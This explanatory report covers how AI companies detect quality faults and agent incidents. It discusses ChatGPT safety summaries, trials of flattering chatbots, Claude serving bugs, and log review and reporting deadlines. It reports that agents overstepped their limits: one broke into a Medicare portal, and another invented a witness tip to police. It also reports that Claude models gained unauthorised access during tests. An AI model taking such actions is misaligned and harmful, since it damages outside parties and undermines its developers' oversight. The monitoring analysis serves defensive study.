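OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a separate model writes when a conversation contains signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use a note in a later conversation if it becomes relevant, for example to refuse to give a dangerous detail or to suggest help. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

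These reported improvements are in how often OpenAI's models responded safely in difficult simulated cases. OpenAI achieved the gains within single conversations by training the model to consider earlier messages, and the other gains by adding the notes.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

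The gains are hard to judge because the announcement omits the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the second would leave far fewer dangerous replies. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, so the extra caution doesn't seem to make ChatGPT less pleasant to use.

The notes cover suicide, self-harm and violence, where a single reply can matter within minutes. They don't yet cover delusions or emotional dependence, which flattery is more likely to feed and which develop over many conversations. OpenAI still depends mainly on tests before release and estimates from samples for those.

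### The privacy objection

To find users in distress, OpenAI has to examine conversations that those users may consider private. A proposed class action alleges that OpenAI let outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Users also have limited control over how OpenAI uses their chats. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that turning off memory does not turn off the safety features that use earlier context, and that if a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if that user has opted out of training.

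The objection is weakest against estimates for all users together. These need only a random sample, and software can do most of the reading and report totals without names. People still have to check some conversations to measure how often the software is wrong, but they could use volunteers' chats or remove identifying details first.

A safety note is more intrusive because it concerns one person. OpenAI's evaluators gave the notes an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A novelist who asks about a character's suicide could get guarded answers for some time afterwards. People who fear that ChatGPT keeps such notes may stop confiding in it, and then OpenAI loses the signal. The case for the notes is still strong when someone may be about to die, provided OpenAI keeps their scope narrow and deletes them soon. Letting users read and correct their notes would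 help with the errors.

Some designs reduce the conflict. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) describes a preview of an OpenAI system that looks for abuse spread over several sessions without giving staff access to the customer's prompts. OpenAI built it to catch misuse, but a similar system could count signs of distress. In February 2026 OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adult users choose a trusted contact to be notified if the user may need support.

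### Following users for longer

Two randomised trials have followed people long enough to compare what they liked with how it affected them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,364 Americans, who either had no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with one that was flattering, neutral or challenging. People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood and rated the conversations as more helpful. But they reported being less satisfied with their contact with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who had tried all three styles chose the flattering one.

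In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its users. Their main trial assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to it every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only four points. People also grew sadder about losing access to the chatbot, especially the friendlier versions, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health. A company that used only the first day's ratings would have overestimated even how much people would enjoy the friendlier versions later.

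Both trials found small effects, and neither could have detected rare crises. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, one or two people in a group of 2,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. OpenAI has enough users to study such crises. It could use a holdout, as in the hospital examples, by leaving a random group on the old version for six months after each major change to ChatGPT's personality.

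Suppose a new version raised the share of users flagged each week by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. A comparison of about 700,000 users in each group would show the rise at three standard errors. But if 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07% were false alarms, as in the earlier example, and only the real cases rose by a fifth, each group would need about 8 million users. The two groups together would still be only 2% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

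The flags alone would not be enough, because a friendlier version may lead people to reveal distress they already had. OpenAI would also have to ask volunteers in both groups about sleep, loneliness, contact with friends and treatment for mental illness, and count those who stop answering, since people in the worst state may drop out first. Such surveys are hard to interpret without random assignment. In an earlier study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because lonely people use ChatGPT more.

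A holdout delays improvements for some users, and six months is a long time when models change every few weeks. If the holdout stays on one old version while everyone else gets several updates, the comparison shows only the combined effect of those updates. OpenAI could limit long holdouts to changes in personality and memory, and end one early if either group did clearly worse. A staged rollout would still be useful for catching faults that show up within days.

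The company would also have to decide beforehand which outcomes count. In October 2025, after users complained that the safer GPT-5 was colder, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If the company judged a holdout by daily users, a version that made lonely people more dependent on ChatGPT could count as a success.

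## Faults that lowered the quality of Claude

OpenAI detected the flattery in ChatGPT within about three days, partly because the update reached everyone at once. Anthropic has taken up to about a month to correct faults in Claude that each lowered the quality of answers for only some users. Programmers can often tell within minutes that Claude has given a bad answer, and many complained, so late labels did not cause the delay.

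Anthropic notices outright failures much sooner than drops in quality. On 16 June 2026, requests to several Claude models began to fail, and the failure rate reached about 10%. The company announced an investigation six minutes after the failures began, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). A failed request produces an error code, which software can count, but a request that Claude answers badly looks normal in the logs.

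### Two sets of overlapping faults

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, covers three bugs in the servers that run Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers three changes to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude read and edit a programmer's files. Anthropic doesn't date the complaints separately for each fault, so some entries below are approximate.

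| Fault | Introduced | First complaints | Investigation | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Late August | 4 September |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | Late August | Late August | 28 August (Opus models), 2 September (Sonnet 4) |
| Most probable word dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Late August | Late August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |
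| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Soon after | Early March | 7 April |
| Reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | Not dated | Over a week to find the cause | 10 April |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | Not dated | Found during the wider investigation | 20 April |

The first bug sent some ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

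The second bug gave a high probability to words that didn't belong, so an answer in English might suddenly include a word in Thai. The third involved how Claude chooses each token from a list of the most probable ones. Since 2024, a rounding problem had sometimes removed the most probable token from the list, and engineers had added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug that the workaround had been hiding. Whether this bug appeared depended on how many requests a chip was handling at once, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

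In March 2026 Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Three weeks later, to save time and money, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. In April the company instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final reply, and these limits made its code worse.

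Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that some users suspected Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, and in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it deliberately chose the March default, after its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence in return for much shorter waits. It told users about the change in a message inside the program.

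### How an average hides a fault

Suppose that 5% of Claude's answers are normally bad, and that the wrong servers raise this to 25%. These two rates are invented, but the shares of traffic are Anthropic's. When 0.8% of requests go astray, the overall rate of bad answers is

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 25% = 5.16%.

The 9p/d² rule gives the number of answers that someone would have to check to detect each rise:

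| Answers checked | Bad answers | Number needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All requests, 0.8% misrouted | 5.16% | 176,000 |
| All requests, 16% misrouted | 8.2% | 440 |
| Misrouted requests only | 25% | 11 |

The rule is rough for numbers as small as 11, and a careful operator might wait for 30. Splitting the results by server type still makes the fault obvious, even though the overall rate hardly changes.

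Checking more answers may not help Anthropic detect a fault from the overall rate. If that rate varies between 4.5% and 5.5% from week to week because people bring harder or easier tasks, then 5.16% is within the normal range, however precisely Anthropic measures it. Comparing servers in the same week removes most of that variation, provided that the servers handle similar tasks.

Splitting answers into groups means more comparisons and so more false alarms, but checking an alarm takes little work when 30 fresh answers from the same group are enough.

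### Why complaints did not reveal the cause

Users always complain about some answers, and only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in early August, so many of the complaints then probably had nothing to do with the bug. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often prove unfounded. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change, which looked routine. By then, three bugs were causing different symptoms on different models, and the reports seemed to contradict one another.

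Anthropic's tests in 2025 didn't show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and completes the task. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. These rules protect people who share confidential code, so the company can't simply drop them.

In 2026, the deletion bug was hard to find because staff weren't using quite the same product as customers. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug hard to reproduce. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

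A known cause can also distract from an unknown one. On 6 April Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, answered a user's detailed complaint by pointing to two deliberate changes: the new default and a February feature that lets Claude decide how long to reason. The deletion bug had been live for 11 days when he replied, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. His answer was reasonable, because the user's data showed a decline that began weeks before the bug.

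That complaint rested on an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo. Claude read 6.6 files per edit in early February, 2.8 from mid-February and 2.0 from 8 March. An operator can calculate this ratio within hours and without labelled data, so it is a promising proxy for careless work.

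The report is weak evidence about the three faults. Most of the drop came before the first of them, and it may reflect February's new model or a change in the user's own habits, since the user went from running at most three sessions at a time to ten or more. The report also describes a script that caught Claude trying to stop too early. It did so 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote the script in response to the problem, so it may not have been running earlier. Changes in one person's habits would matter much less in data from thousands of users.

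### Testing the live service

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. In such tests, engineers send tasks with known answers through the same route as customers' requests and chart the results. This method would have suited the dropped-word bug, which depended on how busy a chip was and might never have appeared on a lightly used test machine. Stray characters are even easier to find, because software can look for Thai letters in answers to English questions without knowing the right answer. Anthropic has added such a check to its release process.

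For the misrouted requests, the benefit depends on whether Anthropic records which type of server handles each test. If it had run 1,000 tests a day while 0.8% of traffic was misrouted, about eight a day would have gone to the wrong servers. With the invented rates above, Anthropic would have needed about six months to detect the fault from the overall score, or half a day if 16% of traffic had been misrouted. With the server type recorded, it could have identified about 30 misrouted tests in four days, enough to find the bug by 9 August instead of in September.

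Testing the models directly would have missed all three faults of 2026, because the faults were in Claude Code, not the underlying service. To catch them, tests would have had to run in the public version of Claude Code. Some would also have had to pause mid-task for over an hour, because the deletion bug started only after a pause that long.

Continuous tests use computing capacity that could serve customers, and Anthropic told Fortune in April 2026 that its infrastructure was stretched. The results are also noisy. Anthropic has found that scores on coding tests depend on the computing resources available to the model, so a lower score may come from the test machine. Confirming a small drop takes many tasks. If Claude solves 60% of tasks, a fall to 57% reaches three standard errors only after each version attempts about 4,800 tasks, or fewer if both attempt the same ones.

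Customers can run a much cheaper check for model changes themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and track the probabilities it gives for the first token of its reply. Checking every hour costs about $0.14 a year, against $146 or more for the older methods they compared. Only some suppliers reveal these probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look instead for prompts to which a model gives two different first tokens about equally often, because even a tiny change in the model then makes one token more common than the other.

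Both methods detect that something has changed, but the change may be an improvement. They are also poor at finding a fault that affects a small share of traffic. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, there is only about an 8% chance that any of ten requests will reach one.

### Staged rollouts and waiting periods

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, waits, compares them with everyone else, and widens the release if nothing looks wrong. As in an A/B test, the comparison is fair because both groups use the product at the same time.

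In 2025 Anthropic already released software to small groups first, but the server bugs still got through. Testing on a small group doesn't make a fault that affects only a small share of requests any easier to detect. If 0.8% of the group's requests are misrouted, its rate of bad answers is also 5.16%, and comparing it with another group takes even more answers than comparing it with a known baseline. Introducing the traffic change of 29 August in stages would have been more useful, because fewer requests would have been misrouted while Anthropic looked for the cause.

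In April 2026 Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make Claude less capable. The deletion bug is the strongest argument for both measures. It appeared only after a user had been away for an hour, so a rollout that widened after 30 minutes would have missed it, but one that waited a few days would have included many sessions with breaks that long. The bug also made Claude Code send text that its servers would otherwise have had in temporary storage, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early. Software automatically records whether text was already in storage, so comparing returning users with and without the change would probably have exposed the bug within days.

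However, Anthropic had meant this change only to save time and money. A rule limited to changes expected to affect intelligence might not have covered it, so the waiting period should apply to every change in what the model receives as input.

A gradual rollout can also limit harm that it doesn't detect. The limit on reply length was live for four days before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in quality. If only 5% of users had received it during those days, the other 95% would have been unaffected. Anthropic knew that the March default lowered quality but misjudged how much users would mind. Leaving a random group on the old setting could have revealed this mistake sooner than five weeks of complaints did.

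Waiting delays improvements as well as faults. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of Claude Code on both 17 and 18 April. If each version had to wait a week, several would be on trial at once, and the company would have to keep their test groups separate. Urgent security fixes need to be released sooner than that.

### Finding the change responsible

Anthropic found the harmful length limit by removing lines from Claude's standing instructions one at a time and repeating the tests. If quality recovers without a line, that line was causing harm. Each line needs its own round of tests, so testing 40 lines at 4,800 tasks each would take 192,000 tasks. The method can also miss a fault with two causes. If two lines each require short answers and either is enough to cause the harm, removing one changes nothing, so engineers also have to try removing related lines together. Deletions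 can also cause faults. The dropped-word bug appeared when engineers deleted a workaround they thought they no longer needed.

Anthropic also said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. This would have removed some of the differences that hid the deletion bug, but only if staff also left the internal server experiments. Even then, the display change would still have suppressed the bug in most sessions. Staff would probably not have identified the misrouted requests, because at a rate of 0.8% they would have seen the same occasional bad answers as customers. The drawback is that fewer employees try new features before release.

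OpenAI went further when users complained about Codex, its coding program, in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company moved all its staff to the public setup and removed more than 60 optional settings, which left fewer possible causes. It also linked each piece of feedback to the hardware that had produced the answer. Engineers found no single large fault, but they did find that some older machines performed slightly worse and that a bug affecting less than 0.25% of sessions made Codex switch languages mid-sentence. The search missed another problem, according to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, in which the user johnzfitch describes tracing it in January 2026 to a change that OpenAI had released a month before publishing these findings.

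Connecting complaints to hardware and versions would probably have helped Anthropic most with the misrouted requests. A list of changes by date would have shown the traffic change next to the jump in complaints on 29 August. But when a company changes something almost every day, every jump follows some change, so dates alone are weak evidence. Comparing complaints per 1,000 requests with and without each change is better. For the first three weeks of August, that comparison would have required a record of which server answered each request.

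Such records can also rule out a possible cause. When a user submitted five conversations to Anthropic, bcherny checked the settings and found that every request had asked for high effort, so the March default could not be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the steps where it invented facts. Because the user had chosen to submit the conversations, an engineer could read them without an exception to the privacy rules, though reading them took time.

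An engineer who finds a fault in one model should immediately check every other model that runs the same code. This takes little effort, but neither of Anthropic's lists includes it. On 29 August 2025 the company announced that it had withdrawn a faulty update from Opus 4.1, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). The dates and models match the stray-character bug, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed the dropped-word bug as resolved, but three days later the company found that it also affected Opus 3.

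## AI agents that acted on outside systems, and deadlines for reporting

Programmers noticed Claude's bad answers because the answers appeared on their own screens. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by browsing websites and running commands itself, can also affect people who have never used it and have no reason to check what it did. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of the Australian government, and an Anthropic agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The agency and the police found out only when the companies told them nearly three months later, although the companies had records of the agents' actions from the first day.

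### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

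Most of the dates below come from documents that the government tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. The dates are in Australian time, except the last two, which are in American time.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| July | After a separate incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI begins to review its agents' past activity |
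| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the Medicare breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and inform the national cybersecurity agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
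| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public at the United Nations |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |

The review also found activity at three other Australian government sites. At one, the agents seem to have downloaded only public material. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

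### The false murder tip

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. It filled in the form as a witness who had seen "someone matching the description", although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

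Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic described the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of unintended behaviour. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

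Anthropic rated the real-world impact of all the cases in its report as minimal. In Philadelphia, the impact was minimal partly because of luck. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to them. A detective who read it would have had no way to know that an AI had made it up.

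### Three delays

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the action to its discovery | 54 days at most | 72 days |
| From discovery to telling the affected party | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| From telling them to public disclosure | About 13 days | 2 days |
| Total | About 96 days | 83 days |

Discovery took longest in both cases, making up more than half of the total time in the Medicare case and almost nine-tenths in the Philadelphia case. OpenAI was much slower than Anthropic to tell the people affected once it knew, though it also had a more serious case to investigate.

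Delaying public disclosure can be useful because it gives the affected party time to repair a weakness before criminals hear of it. In Australia, the two earlier delays left the weakness unrepaired for longer. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that it still existed, so for nearly three months anyone else who found it could have used it.

### Evidence that nobody had read

An agent's mistakes leave evidence immediately, whereas evidence that a radiologist missed a tumour may not exist for years. The agent works by issuing instructions, such as opening a page or sending a form, and the software that runs it normally logs each instruction and the response. The label delay was therefore close to zero in both cases, but the detection delay was long because nobody had read the right log.

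OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age. No one could read the records of all those runs by hand. The affected parties also had records, but even less reason to check them. The police website had stored the tip, and nothing in the text identified the sender as an AI model.

Logs also don't always show whether an action was wrong. OpenAI's agents retrieved survey statistics from a Victorian health agency, and OpenAI said it was unclear whether the agency had meant the statistics to be accessible. Only the agency could answer that, which is a reason to contact affected parties before an investigation is complete.

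### Automated log review

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives figures for a large log review. The incidents it covers were more serious than the Philadelphia tip. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI-driven search used to select the transcripts had missed a set. Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

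Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

With incidents this rare, even an excellent reviewer produces mostly false alarms. These rates are invented, but the number of transcripts is Anthropic's:

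| Harmless transcripts that the second stage wrongly flags | False alarms among 9.2 million | Positive predictive value with four real cases | Staff time at 20 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | 0.04% | 3,070 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | 0.4% | 307 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 92 | 4% | 31 hours |

At a false-flag rate of one in 10,000, one employee would need about two months to check all the false flags. A large company could do this after a serious incident. For a routine review, it could have a second model check each flag, then have staff start with the most serious cases.

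Missed cases are harder to measure than false alarms. Rereading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would show little, because by the 3/N rule a company would have to read three million of them without finding an incident to show that fewer than one in a million contained one. It takes less work to plant simulated incidents in the logs and count how many the review flags. By the same rule, a review that flags all of 60 planted cases probably misses fewer than 5% of similar incidents. This estimate doesn't cover other kinds of incident, and staff can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

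The Philadelphia case may be an example of this. Anthropic published the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, more than seven weeks after Claude sent the tip, but did not find the tip until 28 September. The scan searched for incidents as serious as break-ins, and an invented statement in a public form might not have counted as one even if the scan had covered it.

How often a company runs a review matters as much as how good the review is. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only after the incident in July led it to search its old records. A nightly review capable of recognising the breach would have found it within about a day.

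### Alerts on outside contact

An alert can reveal a problem sooner than a nightly review because it goes off while the agent is still running. Alerts work best when the agent should have no outside contact. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Equipment that recorded every outgoing connection could have triggered an alert during the first such test, with few false alarms, because a test meant to be isolated has hardly any legitimate reason to contact an outside address.

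The alert should come from the network rather than from the agent's own account of its work, because a connection record, like the cameras on Austin's school buses, is independent of the system it monitors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning during one incident that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. A reviewer who relied on that reasoning might have believed it too.

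In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, by contrast, the agents were supposed to use the web, so an alert for every outside contact would have been useless. The company has to separate reading from acting. Suppose its agents carry out 100,000 web tasks a day, and one in 100 involves submitting something other than a search. Flagging those tasks would produce 1,000 alerts a day, which staff would need 33 hours to review at two minutes each. If software can clear 95% of them as known harmless types, staff can review the remaining 50 in less than two hours. The software probably wouldn't have cleared the Philadelphia tip, since few harmless tasks involve a police form.

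A company can also hold submissions of this kind until a person approves them, which prevents the harm instead of detecting it. By the time it published its October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". OpenAI added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. The drawback of cutting off access is that a test on saved copies of websites reveals less about how an agent will behave on live ones, where customers will use it.

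### A contact point for affected parties

OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox that Services Australia uses for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so they saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, although the agency's security operations centre ran 24 hours a day. They then took several days to confirm that the weakness was real. OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny.

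A named contact with a telephone number, agreed in advance, would have saved at least the day and a half before anyone read the email. That is a small part of the 96 days, but it matters if an attack is still under way. Having a known contact would also make it easier to confirm that a notice is genuine, since criminals send fake security warnings.

Companies could discover problems sooner if each agent named its operator and gave a contact address whenever it submitted a form. The website's owner could then report odd behaviour the same day. This would have helped less in Philadelphia, where nobody read the tip. Some websites would also block any visitor that identified itself as an AI agent, which would give companies a reason to leave out this information unless everyone had to include it.

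### Privacy and storage

Reviewing internal test logs raises few privacy concerns because most of the tasks are artificial. But customers' agents may have access to email, medical appointments and confidential business files, and their logs contain whatever they read. As with ChatGPT conversations, a company can limit the intrusion by having software check the list of outside addresses first and opening the contents only when something looks wrong. This check misses harm done through ordinary addresses, since a false tip to the police goes to the same website as a true one.

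Storing logs for longer creates a similar conflict. If the companies had deleted their logs after 30 days, they would have lost the evidence of both cases before anyone looked. Anthropic's January incident took about seven months to find. But old logs are a target for thieves, and the log of a break-in may contain material the agent took. A company could keep a short record of outside contacts for a year or more and delete the full logs sooner, though it might then be unable to reconstruct exactly what happened.

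### OpenAI's disclosure targets

In September 2026, OpenAI set itself a target of disclosing such cases within six business days if they are ready to disclose, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, twelve business days would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The targets don't apply to Anthropic, which took seven business days to tell the Philadelphia police and nine to publish.

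The targets make it easier for outsiders to criticise a late disclosure, but OpenAI decides when a case is ready and whether an investigation is minor. A break-in at a government server probably needs more than a minor investigation. The targets also can't shorten the time OpenAI takes to find a case.

### Legal deadlines

Laws in Europe and the United States set deadlines too:

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Applies from |
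| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident | December 2027 for stand-alone systems, August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
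| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers the incident | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened | January 2027 |
| US medical devices, manufacturers | 30 days; 5 working days if an urgent remedy is needed | The company becomes aware that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or had a malfunction that could | Already in force |
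| US medical devices, hospitals | 10 working days | Staff become aware that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Already in force |

The EU classes AI systems that score loan applicants or decide who gets public benefits as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale by collecting and analysing data on their performance. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, so this monitoring duty has little practical effect for now.

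Every clock in the table starts when someone knows or has reason to believe something, as does the five-day clock for driverless car crashes. The Next Web makes the same point about reporting duties for AI incidents and calls Anthropic's search an account of "how expensive knowing is". The Medicare dates show how much difference each kind of rule could make:

| Rule | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to notice | Total |
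| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (what happened) | 54 | 29 | 83 |
| Notice within 15 days of discovery | 54 | 15 | 69 |
| Notice within 72 hours of discovery | 54 | 3 | 57 |
| Weekly log review, no deadline | Up to 7 | 29 | Up to 36 |
| Weekly log review and notice within 72 hours | Up to 7 | 3 | Up to 10 |

The last two rows hold only if the review would have identified the breach. Even so, reviewing the logs weekly would have saved more time than the strictest deadline.

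A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident can also reward the company for not looking. Suppose two companies run identical agents. One reviews its logs every night, finds ten incidents in a year and reports them all, two of them late. It may be fined, and it is named in ten news stories. The other never reviews its logs, so it reports nothing and misses no deadlines. A regulator that judged safety by the number of reports would conclude that the second company was safer.

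American medical device rules close part of this loophole. For most reports, the deadline runs from when any employee becomes aware of the event, so managers can't delay it by staying uninformed. But the deadline never starts running if a hospital doesn't connect a missed tumour to the software that read the scan, and few public summaries of AI devices describe any study done after launch. Lawmakers could instead count the deadline from when a company should have known, for example when a reasonable review of its logs would have revealed the incident. Regulators would then have to prove what a reasonable review is. Requiring regular reviews and testing them with planted incidents is simpler.

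None of these laws would clearly have covered the two cases of 2026, even if jurisdiction were not in question. California and New York mostly limit mandatory reports to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A duty to monitor products after sale doesn't cover an experimental model that was never for sale. The reports also go mainly to authorities, so a developer could meet its deadline without telling the organisation whose server its agent had entered.

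### Whether to make the duties stricter

Australia plans to close some of these gaps. In November the government announced a regulator for the most advanced AI systems, with financial penalties it has not yet specified. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls during both development and use, and quickly notify the government of "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. These requirements could cover an internal test like the one in June.

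The main argument for stricter reporting duties is that they would protect people outside the company. Services Australia couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about, and it had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's training. A common rule would also keep companies that search their logs thoroughly from looking worse than those that don't. OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls.

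The American government has been less keen on regulation, and on 29 September the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Cooperation may work faster than a law that takes years to pass and apply, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did eventually report their own cases. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, which prompted the first action of a new federal task force. But by mid-October the task force was telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

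A better objection is that few developers could afford to search 481 million transcripts, and a small company required to do so would spend money it might need to prevent incidents. The duty could require frequent reviews for agents that can act on live outside systems and lighter checks for the rest. A low reporting threshold would also send regulators too many trivial cases. OpenAI's agents downloaded what seems to have been public material from an Australian health institute, and a separate urgent report for every such download would make a serious break-in harder to notice.

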